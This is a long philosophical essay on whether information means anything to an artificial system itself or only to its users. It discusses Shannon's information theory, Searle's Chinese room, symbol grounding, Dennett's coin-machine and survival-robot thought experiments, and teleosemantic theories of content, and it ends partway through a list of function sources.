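# Does information mean anything to an artificial system itself, or only to the people and institutions that run it?

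## What it is for information to mean something to a system

One thing can carry information about another, as tree rings do about a tree's age and a fuel gauge does about the petrol in a tank. That information usually means something to somebody, such as a forester or a driver. Philosophers of mind ask whether it can also mean something to the thing that carries it. The question becomes awkward when that thing is a machine that people built, run and can switch off.

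A nurse reads 39 degrees on a patient's mercury thermometer and concludes that the patient has a fever. To the nurse, the reading is about the patient's temperature, but it seems to be about nothing to the thermometer itself. The thermometer does nothing with the reading and would be no worse off if it were wrong.

A bacterium, by contrast, senses the direction of a chemical gradient and swims along it towards food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this example because this behaviour keeps the bacterium alive. No nurse reads the sensor, yet its state seems to mean something to the bacterium.

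Suppose someone asks a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, whether it will rain in Lisbon this afternoon. The program looks up a forecast and answers that it will, and the person takes an umbrella. The program does far more with the forecast than the thermometer does with the heat, but the rain will not affect the program. It is hard to say whether the program is more like the thermometer or the bacterium, partly because "meaning" covers several things that people seldom distinguish.

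### Correlation, counted in bits

Correlation is the easiest of these to make exact. If a lamp that is either on or off replaces the mercury column, and half the patients on the ward have a fever, the nurse faces two equally likely possibilities before looking at the lamp. The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. For two equally likely possibilities, H is 1 bit. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the paper that founded information theory, explains that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit.

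Syntactic information is the statistical correlation between two things, whatever it signifies. One common measure of it is the amount by which knowing the state of one thing reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(patient; lamp) = H(patient) − H(patient | lamp)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the nurse has seen the lamp. If the lamp lights for every patient with a fever and for nobody else, no uncertainty remains, and the lamp carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the patient.

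Errors reduce the information a line carries by more than the share of symbols that arrive wrong. Shannon considered a line that sends 1,000 equally likely 0s and 1s a second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. The line carries 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the noise is so bad that the symbols received have no connection with those sent, half are still right by chance, but no information passes, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The same calculation applies on the ward. A lamp that errs at random for one patient in a hundred carries 0.919 bits, while a burnt-out lamp carries none, even though "dark" is the right signal for half the beds.

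This is an obviously incomplete measure of meaning. It is symmetrical, so the lamp carries one bit about the patient and the patient carries one bit about the lamp, though nobody would call a fever a representation of a lamp. It also depends on the population. In a school where one child in ten has a fever, the same faultless lamp carries only about 0.47 bits per child. Most importantly, the measure ignores which signal goes with which condition. If the lamp were wired backwards, so that it lit for the healthy and stayed dark for the feverish, it would still carry exactly one bit, although a nurse who didn't know about the wiring would be wrong about every patient.

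Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, but he deliberately left meaning out of his theory because he considered it irrelevant to the engineer's problem, which is to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. The designer of a telegraph line cannot know in advance which message a customer will send, so the line has to work for all of them. Its design therefore depends on how many possible messages there are and how probable each one is. Weaver concluded in his commentary on the theory, *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information.

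Weaver also warned against concluding that the engineering has no bearing on meaning. In telegraph code, a dot represents the letter E, and the engineer relies on this representation when choosing the shortest signal for the most common letter. But the dot represents E because people settled on the code, not because of anything in the electrical pulse or the number of bits it carries.

### Being about something, and getting it wrong

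Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Despite the similar name, intentions are only one example of intentionality. An intention to finish an article by Friday is about finishing the article, but intentions are no more essential to the notion than beliefs or judgements, as Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality*.

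Franz Brentano, who brought the term "intentionality" into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental phenomena have it and that no physical phenomenon does. Sentences, maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples, because they are physical and seem to be about things. Philosophers usually respond that such things have intentionality only second-hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes utterances as borrowing theirs from the people who use them to express thoughts. Philosophers therefore distinguish borrowed (or "derived") meaning, which a thing has only because of others' interpretations, purposes or practices, from intrinsic meaning, which it has independently of them. John Searle defends this distinction, and Dennett rejects it.

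The content of a state is what it represents as being the case. The content of a belief that today is sunny makes the belief true on sunny days and false on others. Content differs from reference, which is the thing or things an expression picks out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals but differ in meaning. On most accounts, "Zeus" has content even though there is no Zeus to pick out.

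Correlation is much less specific than belief. Suppose that temperature and air pressure varied together by a law of nature. The mercury column would then carry information about both. The nurse's belief would still be about temperature alone, and she might never have heard of air pressure.

A state misrepresents when it stands for something that is not so. Many philosophers think a thing must be able to misrepresent in order to represent at all, but a theory of meaning can easily fail to allow for this. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. According to one simple theory, a mental state represents whatever always causes it. Since a fox caused Joan's state, cats are not its only cause, and its content has to be "a cat or a small fox is present". Her belief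 would then be true. Any other mistake would be added to the content in the same way, so the theory leaves no room for misrepresentation.

Fred Dretske developed a theory of meaning based on information. On his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and has probability one given the state. This makes false indication impossible. Since representations can be false, representing must be something other than indicating.

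There is still no standard by which the state could count as wrong. Feser (2010), summarising Dretske, discusses a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button. People still count the ring as meaning that someone is at the button, because they gave the doorbell the function of signalling this when they installed it. Similarly, the backwards lamp is wrong about every patient if the electrician meant "on" to signify fever, but never wrong if the electrician meant it to signify health, even though the wiring and the correlation are the same in both cases. Nobody installed the bacterium's sensor, so if the bacterium can be in error at all, the standard must have another source. Dretske and many others propose natural selection.

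### Mattering to the system

What a state of a system is about and whether it matters to the system are separate questions. Ordinary talk of "meaning" does not separate them, as when someone says that a letter meant a lot to her. Even if we knew the content of every state of a system, we could still ask whether any of those states mattered to it. Something matters to a system if it makes a difference to how things go for that system, which presupposes that things can go better or worse for it.

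Being about something and mattering to a system can each occur without the other. An animal's heart matters to the animal but is not about anything. The belief that Napoleon was exiled to Elba has definite content, but most people who hold it would live the same way without it. For the nurse, a thermometer's reading is about the patient's temperature. The reading matters to the patient but does not seem to matter to the thermometer.

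Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that complicates this separation. It senses the direction of food and then swims away from it. Its sensor may carry as many bits about the food as a normal bacterium's, and those bits matter to the mutant because they shorten its life. But the harm alone does not obviously settle whether the mutant has got anything wrong about the world. One could hold that its sensor registers the food correctly and the fault lies in the swimming, or that the state driving it away falsely represents something harmful in that direction.

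The philosopher Tyler Burge raises a general version of this worry against attempts to explain content by biology. He argues that fulfilling a biological function is practical success, and that truth or accuracy is a different kind of success. A false alarm can save an animal's life, and an accurate perception can lead it into a trap. The objection has force against anyone who simply equates being right with doing well. It has less force against Ruth Millikan, one of the main developers of the biological approach, who claims only that a thing must have a function to be about anything, not that a function is enough. Still, an account of why information matters to a system is at best part of an account of what the information is about.

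### The problem with survival

Economists and statisticians have a simpler method that doesn't involve survival. They assign the system a goal and count information as meaningful if it helps the system reach that goal. Tomorrow's share prices, for example, are meaningful to a trader who wants to make money. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the goal, and therefore the meaning, comes from the scientist who assigns it, so the information is meaningful to the scientist rather than to the system. Their worry is understandable, because one could assign the thermometer the goal of being accurate or of always reading 37 degrees, and the meaning would change with the goal.

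Staying in existence looks like a better candidate. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, whether or not anyone is watching. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore define semantic information, or information that is meaningful for a system, as the syntactic information about its environment that the system needs to keep existing. They intend the definition to apply to any physical system, living or not. Under this definition, information seems to mean something to the bacterium itself, without depending on a nurse or a designer.

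A language model poses a problem for survival-based theories of meaning. It exists only as long as someone stores its files and pays for the computers that run it. Its operator, the organisation that runs it and can keep, change or end it, presumably does so because customers find it useful. If its answers about rain stopped matching the rain, customers would leave, and the operator might well replace it. The correlation between its answers and the weather therefore helps keep the model in existence, and a survival-based theory might have to count that correlation as meaningful to the model. But the correlation helps the model survive because people read the answers, judge them and decide whether to keep it. A hospital likewise throws away a thermometer that reads wrongly, and few would say this gives the thermometer meanings of its own.

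It will not do to reply that survival through other people's decisions never counts. A farmer decides whether a sheepdog eats, and partly on how well it works, but nobody infers that the whereabouts of the sheep mean nothing to the dog. Some kinds of dependence must be harmless. To find out which, it helps to separate the things that an artificial system might borrow from people:

- Interpretation: a state of the system stands for something only because someone reads it that way, as the nurse reads the mercury.
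- Function: a state counts as correct or mistaken only because designers or users gave the system a purpose, as householders do with a doorbell.
- Continued existence: the system persists only because people keep it, so that its information helps it to survive only by way of their decisions.
- Word meaning: the system produces words such as "rain" with whatever meaning a community of speakers has given them.

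A system can get its function from people without still relying on them to interpret its outputs or keep it running. An automatic weather station on a mountain might keep running on solar power after its owners have forgotten it. Nobody would interpret its readings or decide whether to keep it, but it would still have the function its designers gave it, and a jammed wind vane would still be a fault. Relying on others for meaning also doesn't always rule out having meanings of one's own. People talk sensibly about diseases they couldn't diagnose, and rely on doctors for what the names mean.

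In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland described a case close to that of a language model. They imagined an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions so fluently that a naive user might take it for another person. On the familiar view they were setting out, it would still be a tool, with "no goals of its own" beyond the derived one of answering correctly. They call this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument. The encyclopedia, like the language model, appears to borrow all four things at once, so we cannot tell from the feeling that nothing means anything to it which of the four is responsible.

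## Intrinsic and derived meaning

People who feel that a talking encyclopedia means nothing by its answers usually rely on the distinction between derived and intrinsic meaning. John Searle made that distinction central to his case against the claim that computers can think. He explained it with three sentences about thirst, which Jafarov (2019) sets out in *Intentionality and Perception*.

Suppose a man says he is thirsty. If he is telling the truth, he wants to drink, and his desire is about drinking however anyone else interprets it. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. If the man says his lawn is thirsty too, he is speaking figuratively, because the lawn absorbs water but has no desires. Searle calls this "as if" intentionality, which he does not count as intentionality at all. If the man says that a French sentence means "I am very thirsty", he is speaking literally, but the sentence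 has that meaning only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

The terms "derived" and "as if" can both apply to the same machine. When an adding machine prints "4", the numeral has derived meaning because people use it for the number four. If someone says the machine knows how to add, that knowledge is merely "as if".

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story of this kind, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a person would answer no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could do the same because it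 had general information about restaurants.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. His argument runs as follows:

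1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shapes alone.
2. The man in the room follows such rules and gives excellent answers, but he understands no Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the man lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.
5. The symbols nevertheless seem to mean something, because programmers and users interpret them. Any meaning they have is therefore derived.

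Searle's Chinese room argument relies on the distinction between intrinsic and derived meaning in its last step. The room produces good answers about hamburgers, and Searle needs to admit this without admitting that anything in the room understands the answers. He can do so by holding that they are about hamburgers only because the people outside can read Chinese.

Some researchers at Berkeley objected to step 3. They said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands. Searle replied that if the man memorised all of it and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand the symbols.

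Searle's reply is weaker than he thinks. He infers that no system inside the man can understand Chinese because the man does not, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a heavy suitcase contains a light shirt. His better point is that the only reason to believe there is an understanding system inside the man is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute. So neither Searle nor the defenders of strong AI have a proof.

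Searle also places the borrowed meaning in the minds of the people who program and use computers, which leaves it ambiguous whether he means borrowed function or borrowed interpretation. The Chinese room bears mainly on interpretation. It suggests that a system does not understand its symbols merely because other people can. It leaves open whether a machine built for a purpose could have meanings of its own, and Searle thinks that one could. He regards brains as machines, and says that a man-made machine could obviously think if it duplicated the brain's relevant causal powers, but he argues that a program alone does not supply them.

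### Grounding symbols in sensing

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this complaint into an engineering problem, known as the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

Harnad compared the situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up a word and finds more Chinese words, and looking those up leads only to others. A classical AI program, which works by applying explicit rules to symbols, seems to be in the same position. Its designers can add any number of links between "rain", "cloud" and "wet" without connecting any of these symbols to actual rain.

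*The Vector Grounding Problem (2023)* points out two differences between Harnad and Searle. Searle's argument applies to all computer programs, including neural networks (systems of simple connected units that learn from examples), while Harnad targeted only symbolic programs. Harnad was also hopeful that the problem could be solved.

Harnad's solution was to connect the most basic symbols to the world through the senses. It starts from two abilities, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) calls "discrimination" and "identification". Roughly, a system discriminates when it can tell whether two inputs are the same and how much they differ, and it identifies an input when it can recognise it as belonging to a kind. He thought these abilities required representations that were not yet symbols. Iconic representations are analogues of what the senses receive, and categorical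 representations keep only the features that stay constant across members of a kind.

A name attached to such a category is an elementary symbol, and the system can build the rest of its vocabulary by combining elementary symbols. A system that could recognise rain and ice could learn "hail" from the description "ice that falls like rain" without having encountered any. Harnad wanted a neural network to link names to objects through sensory input and a symbolic system to combine the names. He thought a network could not combine names on its own, and that the symbols would refer to nothing without the network.

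Searle had already considered a similar proposal from researchers at Yale, who suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. He replied that he could take the computer's place there too. Some of the Chinese symbols reaching him would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the robot's arms, but he would know neither fact and would understand no more than before. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks attaching a camera is enough. It is less clearly an answer to Harnad, because an iconic representation, unlike an arbitrary symbol, has a form that depends on the thing sensed. Searle would see only the symbols at the end of the process, so his reply leaves out the part Harnad relies on.

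Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, raises a more general difficulty for the view that the mind is a digital computer. The computer starts with either meaningful or meaningless symbols. If they are meaningful, their meaning was built in and grounding hasn't explained it. If they are meaningless, the system has no thoughts about anything yet, and Müller holds that grounding a symbol requires such thoughts. For example, a child who learns a word when somebody points at something has to grasp what the person is pointing at.

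The weak point in Müller's dilemma is the claim that grounding always requires thought. In Harnad's proposal, a system learns to sort its inputs, and it can begin with only a sensor and a rule for adjusting to errors. It is harder to establish whether the result is meaning or only a reliable correlation. The proposal does at least secure a causal link between a symbol and a thing. But as *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) notes, Harnad was concerned with reference to physical things and not specifically with aboutness in general.

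Suppose a hospital trains a camera to recognise feverish faces. The camera responds to the faces themselves, so it can sort them without anyone reading its inner states. But the hospital chose the categories and decided during training which responses were errors. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) quotes Tom Ziemke's formulation of the grounding problem, in which meaning must not depend on "an external designer or observer". Like the forgotten weather station, the camera can work without observers, but its standard of error still comes from its designers.

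*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) raises this problem as an objection to systems that link their representations to one another by statistical association but not to anything in the world. This leads to the question of whether words learned from text can refer to things.

### The coin machine in Panama

A vending machine also senses the world directly, and Daniel Dennett used one to ask what determines the meaning of its states. Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a physical state they call Q, which people might read as "this is a genuine quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts the machine into Q, and people call this a mistake.

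As with the backwards lamp, nothing in the machine itself makes accepting a disc a mistake. As a physical object, the machine is just as good a detector of quarters-or-discs. It is a detector of quarters only because the people who designed, built, own and use it intend it to be one.

Now suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboa from the same stock as US quarters, and Dennett reports, on a coin dealer's authority, that standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from quarter-balboas dated 1966 to 1984. The machine therefore accepts quarter-balboas, as its new owners want. A US quarter still produces the same physical state, but accepting one is now an error and accepting a quarter-balboa is correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

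Dennett follows Ruth Millikan on when the change happens. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is its function from the start, and the first one it accepts is a correct identification. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although the owners may soon notice that it is useful and keep it for that reason. Two physically identical machines could therefore accept identical coins, with only one of them identifying the coins correctly. Adding a memory wouldn't help. Dennett imagines a counter that carries on from its American total, but it is hard to see why that number should determine what the machine is now for.

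Searle and many others would accept all this, because they think a vending machine has only derived meaning. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same reasoning to people. He imagines a man called Jones who is taken, without knowing it, to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. Jones looks out the window and sees one. A believer in intrinsic meaning will say that Jones either wrongly thinks he sees a horse or rightly thinks he sees one of the local animals, and that some fact about Jones determines which, even if nobody can discover it. (He might also think neither.) Dennett says there need not be any such fact. What Jones's states are good for and how he came to have them may not settle the matter, and there may be nothing else that could.

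The coin machine alone doesn't establish this. It shows that one kind of function depends on history and surroundings, but someone could accept that human thoughts depend on these things too and still insist that those thoughts have definite meanings. Unlike the machine, Jones also has memories and other beliefs about horses, and he can notice and correct his mistakes. Dennett needs an example of an artefact that has abilities of this kind too.

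### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett imagines a person who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to lie in a hibernation capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with power for over four hundred years. The person's descendants may lose interest, and a fixed installation can't move if somebody decides to build a road through it. So the person builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

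The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and plan for circumstances its designer could not foresee. If other people have had the same idea, it will compete with their robots for fuel, and it may do better by forming alliances with some of them. It will need to keep track of its own inner states, and could comment on them if asked. It will also set itself subsidiary goals, some of them bad, and another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. Yet it exists only because somebody wanted to stay alive until 2401.

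Anyone who holds that artefacts can have nothing but derived meaning must say the same of this robot, however capable it is. It will not really plan or recognise anything. Dennett then points out that the story resembles a familiar account of living things. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve their genes. Dennett's argument is this:

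1. The robot's states have only derived meaning, because its makers designed it to serve an end of their own.
2. Natural selection designed human beings, in effect, to preserve their genes.
3. If design makes the robot's meanings derived, it makes human meanings derived as well.
4. So human beings have only derived meaning.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, quotes Dennett's remark that a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about anything than a shopping list on paper. In both cases, the meaning of the items depends on their role in some larger set of purposes.

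An obvious objection is that genes have no purposes. They cannot want or represent anything, so their intentionality looks merely "as if", and it seems odd that real meaning should depend on it. Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he still thinks it is the right place for the chain of derived meanings to end. If every meaning came from an earlier meaning, the chain would never end, whereas selection can produce meaningful things without meaning anything itself.

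Searle can resist the argument in several ways. He never claimed that computers lack intrinsic meaning because they are man-made, so he need not accept the reason given in step 1. He also rejects step 2. According to Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle holds that hearts have effects, but that their only functions are those people attribute to them because they care about some of the effects. If natural selection gives nothing a purpose, human thoughts cannot derive their purposes from it. Dennett thinks the consequences of this view are too implausible to accept. On Searle's view, airplane wings would really be for flying but eagles' wings would not, and a biologist who thought eagles' wings were for displaying feathers would be no further from the truth than one who thought they were for flight.

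Searle's own test for real intentionality is consciousness. He thinks an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. This would separate people from most machines. But it also makes whether a spider's nervous system represents a fly depend on whether the spider is conscious, and Searle admits he has no idea where consciousness stops among simpler animals.

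Searle argues, in reply to Dennett, that anyone who rejects the distinction between intrinsic and "as if" intentionality must attribute intentionality to everything, because everything obeys the laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following a rule. Jafarov considers this unfair, since Dennett had discussed the example of a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. Physics already explains why the lectern doesn't move, so talk of its desires adds nothing, whereas such talk does help predict what a chess computer will do. This seems a good defence against the charge of absurdity, but it makes intentionality depend on what is useful in explanation, which is what Searle objects to.

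### Causing a state and giving it content

There is a further gap between steps 2 and 4. Human meaning can be derived only if natural selection explains it, and Nanay doubts that Dennett can assume this. He describes an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober in which a mutation gives a mother a useful trait and her daughter inherits it, while the mother's brother lacks the trait and dies. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and she would have it even if her uncle had lived. On this view, selection eliminates some individuals but does not explain the traits of the rest. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain those traits when its effects accumulate over many generations, and philosophers of biology still disagree about this.

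But even a full explanation would not be enough, as Nanay also notes. One thing can explain another without lending it any meaning. Adams and Aizawa (2006), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, press this point. They read Dennett as arguing both that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between derived and original intentionality, and they claim that he establishes neither for the contents of thoughts. (The two claims also fit together badly, since a person who denies the distinction cannot very well place humans on one side of it.)

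Adams and Aizawa hold that street signs and sentences get their content from thoughts, and that thoughts do not get theirs from anything else that has content. They leave open the possibility that meaningful signals, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, came first and that thoughts took their content from these. Even then, something would have content that was not derived. They also allow that people may be born with some representations, but these would not be representations for the genes, because genes make no use of them.

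People read street signs, but genes don't read anything. Jafarov draws the same contrast by separating biological derivation from semantic derivation. People give a sign its content by assigning it something to express. Evolution produced creatures that have thoughts, but it did not assign those thoughts their content, just as parents can cause a child to exist without deciding what she fears.

The philosopher Richard Menary has asked why it should matter how a representation gets its content. *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011) quotes his complaint that Adams and Aizawa recognise no difference in kind between derived and underived content. They can agree that a sign and a belief may have the same content, such as that a bridge is closed. The difference would show if the highway authority redefined the sign. Every such sign would then have a new meaning, but a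 driver's belief that the bridge was closed would not change.

This distinction blocks Dennett's inference as it stands, but he has a reasonable reply. If a state can be mistaken only because natural selection gave it a function, then selection did more than cause the state. It also helped determine what counts as an error, and so what the state is about. Millikan and others hold this view. If they are right, human meanings depend on something outside the individual, though it is a history of selection rather than an interpreter. Whether to call those meanings "derived" is then largely a choice of words. The substantive question is whether selection can fix what a state is about, and the comparison with the robot doesn't answer it.

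The objection to Dennett also weakens the case against intrinsic meaning in the robot. If a designing process can produce a state without supplying its content, then the fact that engineers produced the robot's states doesn't show that they supplied the content. Someone who uses Adams and Aizawa's point to defend the intrinsic meaning of human thoughts needs a further reason not to extend that defense to machines. Engineers, unlike natural selection, did have definite purposes in mind, but appealing to this difference shifts the dispute from who interprets the robot to what the robot is for.

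### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Much of this disagreement comes from using "intrinsic" to exclude different kinds of help. Searle's Chinese room is mainly about interpreters, and Dennett's robot is about purposes. A survival-based theory concerns something else again, namely whether the information matters to the system. A meaning can be intrinsic in any of these senses:

- Independent of interpreters: the state is about what it is about whether or not anyone takes it that way.
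- Independent of others' purposes: the state did not arise to serve anyone else's ends, and nobody else's ends make it correct or mistaken.
- At stake for the system: what the state registers makes a difference to how things go for the system itself.

The robot seems to pass the test about interpreters. If all its engineers are dead by 2100, one of its states will still steer it towards fuel, and will steer it wrong if it leads to an empty depot, even though nobody is awake to read that state. But the robot fails the test about purposes, since all its abilities come from somebody's wish to reach 2401. It is less clear whether anything is at stake for the robot. If it runs out of fuel, the sleeper may die and the robot will stop working, but to conclude that this is bad for the robot, one has to add a theory, such as that continued existence is what counts.

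A sheepdog is also partly a product of other people's purposes, since breeders favoured dogs that watched sheep closely, much as the franchise-holder in Panama might choose a machine for its response to a coin. Yet the dog can see a straying ewe without anyone interpreting what it sees, and it can go hungry or get hurt. Few people would say its perceptions belong to the breeders. One could reply that the breeders only redirected abilities that natural selection had already supplied, which is true of dogs but not of vending machines. Still, originating in somebody else's purposes can't be enough to make a meaning borrowed in every sense, and it can't be the whole reason for thinking that the encyclopedia means nothing by its answers.

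Tree rings are the opposite case. Nobody made them for a purpose, and they vary with a tree's age whether or not anyone looks. But they count as a record, and so can be wrong, only because foresters use them as one. If a tree fails to form a ring in a bad year, a forester who counts the rings will get its age wrong, but the mistake is only the forester's.

A system can also have a great deal at stake in information whose meaning depends wholly on interpreters. Suppose a tourist in the mountains is carrying a printed avalanche warning in a language she can't read. A local guide reads it and makes her turn back. The correlation between the words and the state of the snow saves her life, but only because the guide knows the language. Anyone who equates meaning with information that helps a system survive has to decide whether it matters that the guide had to interpret the warning.

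## Functions given by selection, training and design

Dennett's comparison of people with a hibernation robot left open whether a history of selection can determine what a state is about. Some philosophers think it can, and have developed a family of theories called teleosemantics. On these theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating or, for a desire or an instruction, the function of bringing about.

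A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that hearts are common today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, while the thumping didn't help. This history makes pumping the heart's proper function, meaning what it is for. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did.

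Teleosemantics explains error in the same way. A state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, just as a heart can fail to pump. *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts this as an advantage over other naturalistic theories of meaning. It also describes the approach as controversial because, on this view, an organism's past affects the content of its present thoughts.

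But a thing can persist because of an effect that isn't its function. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a leaky gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who gets close enough to mend it. Few people would say that poisoning repairmen is the hose's function. Defenders of teleosemantics therefore hold that only some kinds of history give things functions, and natural selection is the standard one.

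### The frog and the dark spot

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. In a pond this is usually a fly. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past instead, the frog's visual system enters the same state and the frog snaps. Correlation alone gives no reason to call this a mistake, since the state correlates well with small, dark, moving things in general. Evolutionary history seems to give a reason, because the state helped ancestral frogs catch flies. Its function would then be to indicate flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet would be making a mistake.

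But every fly an ancestral frog caught was also food and a small dark moving thing. If the state means "fly", the frog is wrong about the pellet and would also be wrong about a small edible beetle. If it means "food", the frog is wrong only about the pellet. If it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right about both.

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's perceptual state represents flies or small dark moving things. Where the two always occur together, a frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other, and it does equally well whichever way we describe its behavior. If the content of the state depends on which description we choose, it depends on an interpreter.

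Most defenders reply that selection favours a trait for some of its effects and not others, even when the effects always occur together, as a heart's pumping and thumping do. This is a good answer about hearts, but Karen Neander points out that it doesn't settle the case of the frog, because both properties of the fly contributed. The fly set off the frog's tongue because it was small, dark and moving, and it fed the frog because it was nutritious.

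Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. Here the consumer is the frog's prey-catching system, which helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she takes the state to mean that there is frog food there. Critics object that success also depended on other conditions, such as the fly being free of infection and no hungry crow standing by, and that these are hardly part of what the state means.

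Neander looks instead at the visual system that produces the state. Selection can favour a system only for abilities it has, and a frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value. It responds to size, darkness and movement, so in her view the state represents those features. On this view the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

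Paul Pietroski invented a case as an objection to Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this result. Pietroski objects that the kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state means "red".

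Her theory describes what the kimu see more naturally, while Millikan's better handles properties that have no visible mark, such as nutritiousness. Dennett thinks there doesn't have to be a definite answer for a frog, and David Papineau agrees for any creature without separate beliefs and desires. That seems tolerable for frogs but would be less so for people, who can believe that something is a fly without believing that it is food.

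### Which functions need a designer

Natural selection needs no designer, but it works slowly, and people have thoughts about things that never affected their ancestors. Millikan deals with this by allowing a mechanism to give functions to the things it produces. An octopus has mechanisms that change its skin pattern to match its surroundings, and selection gave them the function of camouflage. On an unfamiliar seabed, they may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever had. Millikan holds that the new pattern has a "derived" function of hiding the octopus in that particular place.

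Learning can produce new functions in the same way. A baby learns to recognise her aunt's face, although none of her ancestors had to recognise this aunt. If the baby's learning mechanism evolved for telling individuals apart by their faces, what she learns has the function of tracking the aunt, and no designer is involved at any point. But if the mechanism that produces a derived function depends on a designer, so does the function. If an army built a machine to paint camouflage, each new pattern would get its function from the army's purpose.

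Fred Dretske gave learning a larger role. His problem case was a bacterium that lives in oxygen-free sediment at the bottom of the ocean. Tiny magnets inside it line up with the earth's magnetic field and so direct it downwards, away from the oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims upwards and dies. This looks like a case of misrepresentation in nature, but one can equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

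In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state has a definite content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. An animal that can learn to recognise danger by smell, then by sound, then by another animal's alarm has a state that tracks the danger rather than any fixed list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of signs is eventually complete. The proposal also seems to rule out error in innate states. Dretske later gave up learning as a condition for having content, but kept it as a condition for content that explains behaviour.

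Learning doesn't require a designer either, although someone may set up the training. A macaque in a laboratory learns where to reach because the experimenter gives it juice for some movements and not for others. In the wild, fruit would reinforce its movements in the same way. Shea argues that the outcomes that reinforced a habit can explain why an animal learned it, and that it is a further question why those outcomes are reinforcing at all. People in experiments will learn which key to press for points they can exchange for money.

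Shea puts these sources together. On his definition, an effect is a "stabilised function" of a system if one of three processes has systematically stabilised the system's production of that effect:

- Evolution: producing the effect has contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind.
- Learning: producing the effect has contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.
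- Persistence: the system is an organism, and producing the effect has contributed directly to its staying alive.

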